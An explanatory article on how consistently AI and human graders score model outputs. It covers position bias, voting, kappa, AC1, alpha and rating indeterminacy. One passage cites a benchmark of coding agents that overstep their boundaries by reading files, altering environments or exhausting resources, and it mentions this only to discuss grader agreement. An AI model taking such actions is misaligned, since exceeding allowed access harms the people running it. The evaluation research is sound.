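| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable only when the two responses stayed in the same order. Swapping them changed the verdict on nearly a fifth of the MT-Bench pairs and more than a third of the JudgeBench pairs.

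Minimax M2.7 had almost the same flip rate on MT-Bench but very little position bias. Position bias is a net measure, so verdicts that favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others largely cancel out. Minimax also gave less consistent verdicts when the order was fixed, which suggests that some of its flips would have happened without a swap. Repeated gradings would therefore help with Minimax but not with Qwen.

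Harder material made most graders less consistent. Average test-retest reliability fell from 0.944 on MT-Bench to 0.913 on JudgeBench, and the average flip rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3%. GPT-4o Mini's flip rate tripled, from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. This is plausibly because JudgeBench's comparisons have objectively correct answers, so a grader that can work them out will tend to keep its verdict, while one that can't may choose based on the order of the responses. All these results are for graders with little or no built-in reasoning, and Norman and colleagues make no claim about how the same models behave with it switched on.

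### People regrading their own work

Much less is known about how consistently people grade AI outputs. Measuring this requires the same person to grade the same output twice, preferably far enough apart to have forgotten the first grade. Researchers in essay grading, physical therapy and clinical diagnostics routinely do this. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, existing benchmarks for generated text contain no such data. SummaC has only one human label for each summary. MT-Bench and SummEval have labels from several people, which show how much those people agree with one another but not whether any of them would give the same grade again.

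Very high agreement between people is indirect evidence that each of them grades consistently. In Tiwari's study, the scores of nine people had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Much random scatter in each person's scores would have lowered that correlation, so these nine were probably very self-consistent on this material. We could infer little from low agreement, because self-consistent graders can still disagree with each other.

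Fatigue is one likely reason a person's grades vary. A tired grader may skim a long output or forget one of the criteria, and so pass something late in the day that they would have failed in the morning. Without repeated grades from the same person, we can't tell from a benchmark how large this effect is for AI outputs.

There is better evidence that people's standards change as they read, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine people with coding experience use a tool for building automatic checks on a model's outputs. The model had to extract entity names from tweets, and the participants marked its outputs as good or bad. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing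 any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

An output that failed early in such a session could pass at the end. Under the argument for identical grades, this doesn't prove that either grade was wrong, because the person applied a different rubric each time, even if its wording stayed the same. The later standard may well be better, but the session's grades then mix two standards, and an output's grade depends partly on when it came up. The straightforward solution is to settle the criteria on a first batch and then grade that batch again. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades.

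One participant did the opposite, twice giving a bad grade to an output they didn't believe was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This made the grades more uniform but less accurate as a record of what the participant thought. Telling human graders to be consistent risks encouraging this.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that criteria changed when experts and lay users reviewed outputs, but questioned how much of this was genuine drift. The outputs people saw may have drawn their attention to some criteria and away from others. The new criteria should apply to future outputs if people have learned something general about the task, but may change again with the next batch if people are only reacting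 to the current one.

The later study reported a similar tendency in models that wrote criteria after seeing outputs. A model grader with a fixed rubric has some protection if it grades each output in a new conversation, because it then carries nothing over from earlier outputs.

### Voting on a borderline answer

Suppose that one of the 200 answers in the audit example is borderline, and the model grader passes it 70% of the time. If each grading is a separate random draw, the chance that two gradings differ is

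0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

The evaluator could instead grade the answer three times and keep the majority verdict. The answer then passes if all three gradings are passes or if exactly two are, which has a probability of

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Whether this helps depends on which grade the answer deserves:

| Gradings per verdict | Chance of a pass | Chance that two such verdicts differ | Chance of error if it deserves a pass | Chance of error if it deserves a fail |
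|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 22% | 78% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% | 8% | 92% |

If a grader passes an answer more often than not, voting over repeated grades makes the verdict more consistent, whether or not the answer deserves to pass. Each additional round of voting makes the verdict more likely to be right if the answer deserves a pass, but makes a false pass more likely if it deserves a fail. An evaluator who looks only at self-consistency will see an improvement in both cases.

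Over a whole set of answers, voting helps if the grader's more frequent verdict is usually the right one. Suppose 30 of the 200 answers are unstable, and the grader is right 70% of the time on 20 of them but only 30% of the time on the other ten. Grading each answer once gives 14 + 3 = 17 correct verdicts on average. A majority vote of three gradings gives about 17.8, and a vote of very many gives close to 20, although the ten answers that the grader usually gets wrong are then almost certain to be graded wrongly.

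### How well the remedies work

The gains from voting in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study suggest that their graders leaned toward the correct grade more often than not. *The Coin Flip Judge* estimated how many votes it takes to get a stable result. On average, it took 11 trials for the majority verdict to have a 95% probability of matching the majority of all 50, and the most variable questions took 15. The study had no reference grades, so these numbers show how quickly a grader's verdict stabilizes but not whether it is right. Since most questions were stable from the start, an evaluator can save money by grading everything two or three times and adding votes only for outputs whose grades differ.

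Averaging scores has the same limitation. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two gradings per essay were enough for the graders' scores to reach an accepted level of repeatability. But on three of the four sets of English essays, the graders' scores still matched a trained person's scores less closely than a second trained person's did.

Setting the temperature to 0 takes less compute than voting, but it can hide which answers are borderline. An answer that splits 70–30 between pass and fail at a higher temperature may pass every time at temperature 0, and the evaluator then can't tell it from a clear pass. Evaluators who need repeatable grades for publication can still use temperature 0 if they separately run the grader with sampling to find which outputs get unstable grades.

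The standard remedy for position bias in comparisons is to grade each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the two verdicts match. This stops a response from winning because of its position, but it doubles the number of gradings and can leave many pairs undecided. With Qwen 3 8B, the verdicts would conflict on more than a third of JudgeBench. The conflicts show where the grader can't tell the responses apart, but a benchmark that needs a winner for every pair will have to use a better grader for the undecided pairs.

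Shuffling the order of the responses at random requires no extra comparisons and is fair to the competing models on average, because it turns position bias into noise. If a grader always prefers the first response, two models will each win about half of their shuffled comparisons. This looks like a close contest, although the results contain no information about either model, and only a test in both orders would reveal the bias.

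Fixing the model version prevents shifts like the 133-point one Sunkavalli measured, but evaluators don't fully control which version they get. Some model names are aliases that can later point to a different model. Providers can also restrict access to an exact version. Sunkavalli has no English scores from Claude Sonnet 4 because its provider restricted access after it had graded the Portuguese essays. Evaluators avoid both problems if they download an openly available model and run it themselves. However, Tiwari's two graders were openly available models that tended to score too high, and keeping them unchanged would preserve that error. When a version change is unavoidable, evaluators can measure how far the scale has moved by grading one set of outputs with both the old and new models, but only while the old one is still available.

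## How agreement between graders is measured

The simplest measure is percent agreement. In the audit example, the model grader and the experts both passed 108 of the 200 answers and both failed 56, so they agreed on 164, or 82%. Some of these matches would have occurred even if the model grader had ignored the answers, and the number depends on how often each side passes an answer. Most other measures of agreement try to correct for these chance matches.

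### From percent agreement to kappa

The model grader passed 66% of the answers and the experts passed 60%. Suppose the model grader had kept its pass rate but chosen which answers to pass by lottery. On average, both sides would then have passed 0.66 × 0.60 = 39.6% of the answers and both would have failed 0.34 × 0.40 = 13.6%, so they would have agreed on 53.2% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares the observed agreement with this baseline:

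kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.82 − 0.532) ÷ (1 − 0.532) = 0.288 ÷ 0.468 ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the lottery would give, and a negative value means less. The same formula can be written in terms of disagreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement) = 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.468 ≈ 0.62

The two sides disagreed a little over a third as often as they would have if grades had been drawn at random. Neither version assumes that anyone actually guessed.

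Researchers often describe kappa with labels from the statisticians Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline. The audit's kappa just reaches "substantial", but with 200 answers its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.73, so the true value could easily be "moderate".

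### Scales with more than two grades

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the grades:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is usually the distance itself (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). Suppose two graders score 90 outputs from 1 to 3, and each gives every score 30 times. They match on 50 outputs and differ on 40. The results depend on whether the 40 differences are between neighbouring scores or between the two ends of the scale:

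| The 40 disagreements | Exact match | Kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All between neighbouring scores | 56% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All between 1 and 3 | 56% | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa are the same in both rows, although the graders in the second row contradict each other completely on 40 outputs. Changing the weights alone raises weighted kappa in the first row from 0.50 to 0.67.

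For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead. It splits the variance of the scores into a part that comes from differences between the outputs, a part that comes from some graders being stricter than others, and a remainder:

intraclass correlation = output variance ÷ (output variance + grader variance + remaining variance)

If one grader gives four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the output variance is 1.67, the grader variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is 0. The intraclass correlation is 1.67 ÷ 2.17, or about 0.77. A second version of the correlation leaves out the grader variance and gives 1 here, because both graders put the outputs in the same order with the same spacing. The first version suits an evaluator who compares scores with a fixed threshold, and the second suits one who only ranks models and has every grader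 score all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that quadratic weighted kappa is an estimate of the intraclass correlation, so the two should usually be close. If the published score is the average of several graders, the evaluator divides the grader and residual variances by the number of graders. Averaging the two graders in this example raises the first version from 0.77 to about 0.87.

Graders can differ greatly in strictness while ranking outputs similarly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) compared the relevance scores that six model graders and human raters gave to legal search results, on a scale from 1 to 4. LLaMA2-70B matched the human score only 26% of the time and had a kappa of 0.07, but its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.68, the second highest of the six. It would be a poor choice for deciding whether a result deserves a 3, but could still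 be useful for sorting results.

### More than two graders

With three or more graders, an evaluator could calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair, but that gives many numbers. Fleiss' kappa combines them into one. For each output, it takes the share of pairs of graders who match, and it averages these shares over all outputs. Chance agreement comes from pooling everybody's grades:

chance agreement = (pooled share of passes)² + (pooled share of fails)²

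Fleiss' kappa pools the grades but is otherwise calculated in the same way as Cohen's kappa. Because of this pooling, it suits a project in which each output gets the same number of graders but not necessarily the same people.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes a medical study in which three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators chose "individual" 53, 57 and 51 times. The paper reports an observed agreement of 0.842, which is 48 of 57 and fits the number of trials on which all three matched. On each of the other nine, two evaluators agreed and the third differed, so one of the three pairs matched. The average agreement over pairs is therefore (48 + 9 × ⅓) ÷ 57, or about 0.895. Chance agreement is 0.942² + 0.058², or about 0.890, so Fleiss' kappa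 is only about 0.04. With more than two graders, "observed agreement" can mean either the share of items on which all graders match or the average share of pairs that match, and a formula for kappa needs the second.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

where the evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. It can therefore handle pass-or-fail verdicts, ordered scales and numerical scores. It also works when some graders have skipped some outputs, because it uses whatever pairs of grades exist. This makes it a good default for large grading projects, in which missing grades are common.

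In the audit example, the two sides gave 252 passes and 148 fails in total. Two of those 400 grades drawn at random would differ with a probability of 2 × 252 × 148 ÷ (400 × 399), or about 0.467. The observed disagreement rate was 0.18, so alpha is 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.467 ≈ 0.615. Cohen's kappa is also 0.615, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.614. For two graders with similar pass rates and no missing grades, the three measures give nearly the same result.

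### When almost everything passes

Suppose two graders each pass 95% of 200 outputs and agree on 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

High agreement with a kappa near or below zero is called the kappa paradox. It matters for AI evaluation because one grade is often much more common than the others. For example, most outputs of a good model pass, and most outputs in a safety test are harmless.

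Kappa is lower when most answers deserve the same grade, even if the grader is no worse. If the model grader in the audit kept its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.70 but graded a better model, 95% of whose answers deserved to pass, its agreement with the experts would rise from 82% to 89%. Its kappa would fall from 0.62 to 0.34, because chance agreement would rise to 83%. Kappas from benchmarks with different shares of good answers therefore can't be compared directly.

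The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids these low values. It uses the same formula as kappa but replaces chance agreement with

2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the average pass rate of the two graders. (For K categories, it is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the categories, divided by K − 1. A weighted version for ordered scales is called AC2.) This chance term never exceeds 0.5 and gets smaller as grades become more lopsided, whereas kappa's gets larger.

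*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* explains that AC1 assumes every grader gets the easy cases right and guesses on the hard ones, with each answer equally likely. AC1 therefore suits graders who are reliable on most outputs and guess at random on a few, but not a grader that passes whatever it can't work out.

The same paper shows that Gwet's formula is a biased estimate even if the model is right. In the audit example, graders disagree on 18% of the answers. Under the model, they disagree on half of the hard cases, so 36% of the answers are hard and the graders match by luck on half of those, or 18% of all answers. AC1's formula, which uses only pass rates, puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%.

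Some hypothetical graders show how far these measures can diverge from one another and from balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity).

| Grader | Share of answers that deserve a pass | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The audit example | 60% | 82% | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| The same grader with a better model | 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
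| Fails 5% of answers, all of them wrongly | 95% | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Passes everything | 95% | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

### Is the low kappa a fault?

Zec and colleagues recommend using AC1 in all cases. For model graders, Pradhan and colleagues found Krippendorff's alpha misleading when grades are skewed, and they recommend choosing a grader using AC2 together with rank correlations.

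However, their results don't show much of a problem with alpha. GPT-4o came first of the six graders on every measure, so an evaluator would have chosen it using either alpha or AC2. Mistral came second and the smaller Prometheus 2 model came last on both coefficients. The comparison also covers only search relevance. The study doesn't report alpha or AC2 for hallucinations in answers, where its grades were most lopsided.

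The study also gives a mistaken mathematical explanation for AC2's stability, attributing it to a denominator proportional to 1 minus the sum of the squared category shares. That quantity is the expected disagreement in alpha, and it shrinks when grades are lopsided. If 90% of grades are passes and the rest are fails, it equals 0.18, while AC1's denominator is 0.82.

The case for treating a low kappa as a correct warning is stronger. In the example with a kappa of −0.05, the graders each failed ten outputs but never failed the same one. If the purpose of grading is to find bad outputs, the 90% agreement is misleading and the kappa is right. AC1 has the opposite problem, since it gives 0.95 to a grader that passes everything and only 0.87 to one that catches 70% of the bad answers.

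In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini-3-Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 for changes to the system's environment and −0.02 for exhausting its resources. The paper attributes the last two values largely to the rarity of such violations.

The rarity of violations can't by itself explain a negative kappa. Kappa is negative only if the number of cases both graders flag, times the number neither flags, is smaller than the number only one grader flags, times the number only the other flags. When few cases are flagged, one or two shared flags would usually be enough to make kappa positive, so the model and the annotators must have flagged almost entirely different cases. There may have been too few violations to conclude that the model is bad at finding them, but the result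 provides no evidence that it can find them.

A low kappa deserves less attention when nearly all the items call for the same grade. In one validation set in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 preferences. If all 49 favoured the same side, kappa would be exactly 0, because one of the annotators would never have chosen the other side. Nobody could tell from such a set whether the annotators can recognise the exceptions. The paper omits kappa because its sets are deliberately skewed, and reports percent agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa. With two possible grades, PABAK is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so it adds no information to percent agreement.

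*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) rejects both sides' coefficients for choosing a model grader. It argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true grades are known, because the aim is to measure accuracy, not consistency with another grader. The hypothetical graders support this, since balanced accuracy stays at 0.80 when only the mix of answers changes and is about 0.5 for both useless graders. But it requires reference grades that can justifiably be treated as true, which two people who disagree about what counts as a harmful reply don't have.

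Balanced accuracy is also imprecise when there are few bad outputs. If only ten of 200 answers deserve to fail and the grader catches seven, the estimated specificity is 70%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Kappa is just as unstable in such cases. In the example with no shared fails, if the graders had agreed on one fail and both pass rates had stayed the same, kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.05.

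Sensitivity and specificity are therefore the best choice when there is a trusted reference. Without one, evaluators should report kappa alongside percent agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports alpha, kappa and percent agreement together because nearly every verdict on some of its questions was "no". Evaluators who add AC1 should not apply Landis and Koch's labels to it. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. The grader with an AC1 of 0.87, for example, had a kappa of 0.34.

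### Five coefficients that are one number

Papers on model graders often report several coefficients. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that five of the common ones are always equal on pass-or-fail grades, so reporting more than one of them adds no evidence. The five are Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation, for example, is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. Two possible grades give only two ranks, so replacing grades with ranks relabels them without changing the correlation.

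Cohen's kappa differs slightly. In the audit, the model grader gave 132 passes and 68 fails, and the experts gave 120 passes and 80 fails. Phi and kappa have the same numerator, the product of the two kinds of match minus the product of the two kinds of mismatch:

108 × 56 − 24 × 12 = 5,760

Kappa and phi both divide the same number by an average of 132 × 80 = 10,560 and 120 × 68 = 8,160. Kappa uses the ordinary average, 9,360, which gives 0.615. Phi uses the geometric average (the square root of the product), about 9,283, which gives 0.621. The ordinary average is always at least as large, and the two are equal only if both sides pass the same number of answers. Kappa therefore differs from phi only by a reduction for the mismatch in pass rates.

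The reduction is larger when the pass rates are further apart. If the model grader passed 60 of the 120 deserving answers and none of the others, phi would be 0.53 and kappa 0.44. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend kappa partly because the gap between the two statistics reveals the mismatch in pass rates. But the pass rates, 30% and 60%, already show both the mismatch and which side is stricter.

None of these coefficients can show whether the model grader is too lenient or too strict. If the audit had found 12 false passes and 24 false fails instead of the reverse, they would all have had the same values, even though the grader would have been too strict rather than too lenient. Publishing the four counts shows the direction of the errors.

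On scales with more than two grades, the three correlations measure different things and are no longer equal. Of the 24 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed, most of those that reported several correlations used such scales. Their warning against counting equal correlations as separate evidence is correct, but their survey doesn't show that this mistake is common.

### Outputs that a grader cannot assess

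Many rubrics let a grader answer "cannot assess" when an output doesn't contain enough information. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items:

| Human grade | Model: met | Model: not met | Model: cannot assess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Met | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Not met | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Cannot assess | 5 | 5 | 10 |

There are three common ways to calculate agreement from such a table:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items used | Agreement | Kappa |
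|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 71% | 0.42 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70% | 0.39 |
| Keep it as a third grade | 100 | 60% | 0.37 |

Each row measures something different. Leaving out items on which either side abstained measures agreement only on the items both sides graded. This equals agreement on all items only if the two sides would have agreed equally often on the rest, which is unlikely because people and models tend to abstain on hard cases. A grader can raise its agreement figure by abstaining more often, so the figure has to be published with the share of items it graded.

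Counting "cannot assess" as "not met" fits a rule that an output gets credit only for demonstrated merit, but it hides the difference between a grader that finds a fault and one that has too little information to judge. Keeping the three grades separate preserves that difference and also measures whether graders agree on when an output can be graded. The evaluator then has to decide whether a disagreement between "met" and "cannot assess" is as serious as one between "met" and "not met", and a weighted kappa will depend on that decision.

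The kappas differ only slightly in this example because the model and the human abstained equally often and on many of the same items. Ties between two responses raise the same problem, and their effect can be much larger.

### Does 85% agreement mean a kappa of 0.48?

Norman and colleagues report that all 21 of their model graders scored much higher on percent agreement than on kappa. On MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons, the gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. They conclude that a grader with 85% agreement on this benchmark has a kappa of about 0.48.

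These numbers don't fit together. The study describes the labels (first response better, second better, or tie) as balanced, with a chance agreement of about one third. On that basis,

kappa = (0.85 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.78

Without ties, chance agreement would be about one half and kappa would be 0.70. For kappa to be 0.48 with 85% agreement, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which would require very lopsided labels. For a given number of labels, chance agreement is lowest when the graders use them all equally, which contradicts the study's explanation that the gap is large because balanced labels raise chance agreement.

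A likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues say that their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called ties. They don't say this about kappa, and they list "tie" as one of the benchmark's labels. If kappa includes ties, the study subtracts a kappa for all comparisons from a percentage that excludes ties.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports figures that support this explanation. Excluding ties raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 66% to 85% and reduced the number of comparisons from 1,343 to 859. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the value that Norman and colleagues associate with 85%.

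Their other two benchmarks provide a further check. JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, have a correct choice for every pair. If the two positions are correct equally often, chance agreement is about one half and kappa should be close to twice the percent agreement minus 1:

| Grader and benchmark | Percent agreement | Kappa expected without ties | Reported kappa |
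|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, RewardBench | 94.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, JudgeBench | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, MT-Bench | 84.8% | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B, RewardBench | 82.9% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 8B, JudgeBench | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MT-Bench | 81.0% | 0.62 | 0.41 |

For all 21 graders, the reported kappa is within 0.09 of the expected value on the two benchmarks without ties, but 0.19 to 0.25 below it on MT-Bench. Ties may be the cause, but the study doesn't give the counts behind its kappas, which are needed to confirm this. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict, which would settle the question.

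If the explanation is right, the kappas may well be correct as measures of agreement with ties included. But the correction for chance would account for only about 15 to 17 points of the gap at this level of agreement, and most of the remaining 20 or so would come from comparing different sets of items. Kappa is still worth reporting alongside percent agreement, but "85% agreement means a kappa of 0.48" is not a reliable rule of thumb.

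### What a report of agreement should state

The MT-Bench figures would have been easy to check if the study had printed a table of counts for each grader. For pass-or-fail grades, four counts are enough to recalculate every coefficient above. Rao and Callison-Burch's checklist of eleven reporting practices includes the table of counts, the type of scale, the treatment of ties and abstentions, and how often these occur. For an ordered scale, readers also need the weights. Studies should give a coefficient's full name, because "agreement of 0.62" could be a percentage, a kappa or a correlation.

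If a rubric has several criteria, the report should state whether kappa was calculated for each criterion or for all verdicts together. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of outputs on one criterion and 10% on another. On each criterion, they disagree on 20% of the outputs and never give the rarer grade to the same output. Kappa is then −0.11 on both criteria. Pooling the verdicts gives an overall pass rate of 50%, a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.60. The pooled kappa is higher only because the graders agree that one criterion is easier than the other, and it doesn't show whether they can tell good outputs from bad ones.

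Kappa is undefined for a criterion if both graders pass every output, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend listing such a criterion with its counts and marking the coefficient as not available, since dropping the criterion or entering a 0 would distort the average.

A confidence interval for kappa has to reflect how many answers the graders saw. Fifty answers graded on 20 criteria produce 1,000 verdicts, but a grader that misreads one answer may get many of the verdicts on it wrong. To allow for this, an evaluator can draw whole answers at random, with replacement, recalculate kappa for each new set, and use the spread of the results to set the interval. Drawing individual verdicts instead would usually make the interval too narrow.

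An adequate report on the audit example could be as short as this:

A model grader and human experts separately graded 200 answers, drawn at random from 1,200, as pass or fail. Both passed 108 and both failed 56. The model passed 24 that the experts failed, and the experts passed 12 that the model failed. Agreement was 82% and Cohen's kappa was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.73). With the experts' settled grades as the reference, the model's sensitivity was 0.90 and its specificity was 0.70.

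## What disagreement between graders shows

The model grader and the experts disagreed on 36 of the 200 audited answers. The audit counts all 36 as the model grader's mistakes, because it treats the experts' settled grades as correct. But graders can also disagree because they read the rubric differently, or because the rubric allows either grade. An evaluator can't tell from a kappa of 0.62 which of these three causes is responsible, and each requires a different fix.

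### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a model answers that 17 × 24 is 408. One grader passes the answer, and another fails it because of a multiplication error the grader made.

Suppose the rubric says that a summary must be "short", and the model writes one of 90 words. One grader takes "short" to mean under 100 words and passes the summary. Another takes it to mean a sentence or two and fails it. Neither grader was careless, and a word limit in the rubric would have prevented the disagreement.

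In a third case, a model gives sound advice on preparing for a job interview but leaves out one useful point. The rubric defines a 3 as "helpful with gaps" and a 4 as "helpful with minor gaps". Two graders who understand those definitions the same way could still give different scores, and both would be defensible.

Three tests help to separate these causes:

| Cause of the disagreement | Both graders regrade separately | The evaluator clarifies the rubric | Each grader lists every acceptable grade |
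|---|---|---|---|
| A grader erred | Ends if the error was a slip | Usually remains | The lists usually have no grade in common |
| The rubric is vague | Usually remains | Ends | The lists may have no grade in common |
| More than one grade is defensible | May come and go | Remains | Both grades are on both lists |

Regrading catches slips but not misconceptions, since a grader who misunderstands a topic will make the same error again. Written reasons are more useful for finding misconceptions. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries, asked annotators to explain each verdict on factual consistency. The explanations showed that annotators had often marked a sentence as inconsistent when the problem was something else, such as an incomplete summary. The researchers then removed the mistaken labels without knowing which model had written each summary. As described, this review looked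 only for sentences wrongly marked as inconsistent, so it would not have found factual errors the annotators had missed.

The annotators did not explain their relevance grades, and their agreement on relevance stayed low even after several rounds of targeted feedback. Many of those summaries may have had more than one defensible grade. The feedback may also not have addressed what the annotators disagreed about, which written reasons might have revealed.

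*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguous tasks, where the instruction lacks the context needed to tell what its writer meant, from vague ones, where a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. An evaluator can clarify an ambiguous task by adding the missing context to the prompt, but a vague task needs a definition of the concept that graders can apply to every output.

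These tests could change the result of the audit. If the experts re-examined the 36 disputed answers and accepted either verdict on ten of them, only 26 of the model grader's verdicts would count as errors, and its error rate would fall from 18% to 13%.

### What forcing a single grade does

Evaluators usually validate a model grader by collecting several human grades for each output, reducing them to one "gold" grade, and counting how often the model grader matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to this procedure when more than one grade is reasonable. It uses "indeterminacy" for any such case, including those where the rubric has several valid readings.

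The procedure can prefer the worse of two graders. Suppose the rubric settles the verdict on 60 of 100 outputs and allows either verdict on the other 40. People who have to choose tend to be cautious and fail all 40. Grader A is right on all 60 settled outputs and passes the other 40. Grader B is right on only 45 of the settled outputs but, like the people, fails all 40 that could go either way.

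| Grader | Matches the single human grade | Gives a defensible grade |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 85% | 85% |

An evaluator who counts matches will choose grader B, which makes 15 real errors, over grader A, which makes none.

Collecting more single grades would not show whether graders disagree about which verdicts are acceptable. If half of a large group passes an output and half fails it, everyone may consider both verdicts acceptable, or the group may consist of two camps that each accept only one. The single grades are identical either way. Guerdan and colleagues therefore ask raters for a "response set", which contains every grade the rater considers reasonable, and compare the model grader with those sets.

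They tested both approaches on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Graders chosen using single grades performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, though the loss on a given task may be smaller.

An early version of the paper explains the effect with simulations and a case study. In the simulations, random human errors distorted the selection of a grader less than forced choices did. Human errors lower every candidate grader's measured agreement, so they often leave the ranking unchanged. Forced choices favour whichever candidate happens to settle borderline cases the way people do. The number of human grades per output also mattered. With only one, the decision to allow or remove an output differed in 30% of cases from the decision the whole population of raters would have produced.

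The case study used online comments that people had rated as very toxic, toxic, or "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody had asked these people which other ratings they would accept, so the researchers tried several assumptions about how many of those who chose the last option would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each model grader's decision to allow or remove a comment matched the decision implied by the human ratings:

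| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 matches the most common human rating most often, and choosing a grader this way gives the same result in every row because the recorded ratings never change. Yet Mistral Small does much better in the last two rows. This doesn't necessarily make it a discerning grader, since a grader that flagged every comment would produce the same pattern if the assumptions made more and more comments count as toxic, until all of them did. But the table shows that the choice of grader can depend on information that single grades don't contain.

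A rater who includes every grade in a response set to save effort makes every model grader look right, so evaluators should report how many grades raters accepted on average. Response sets also take more time to collect, but an evaluator could collect them only for a random sample, which would show how common indeterminate outputs are.

### Agreement reached by conferring

The benchmark *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected human scores for the summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, agreement among the experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second.

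*HaRiM+* (2022), a later paper on summary evaluation, attributes the improvement to new instructions given to the experts after the first round. But the experts could also see one another's first-round scores when they reconsidered the summaries they had disagreed on. Suppose three experts score a summary 2, 4 and 4, and the first raises the 2 to a 4 after seeing the other scores. Agreement goes up whether the 2 was a mistake or came from the only expert who noticed a false statement. The second kappa therefore can't show how closely three experts would agree if they worked separately under the new instructions.

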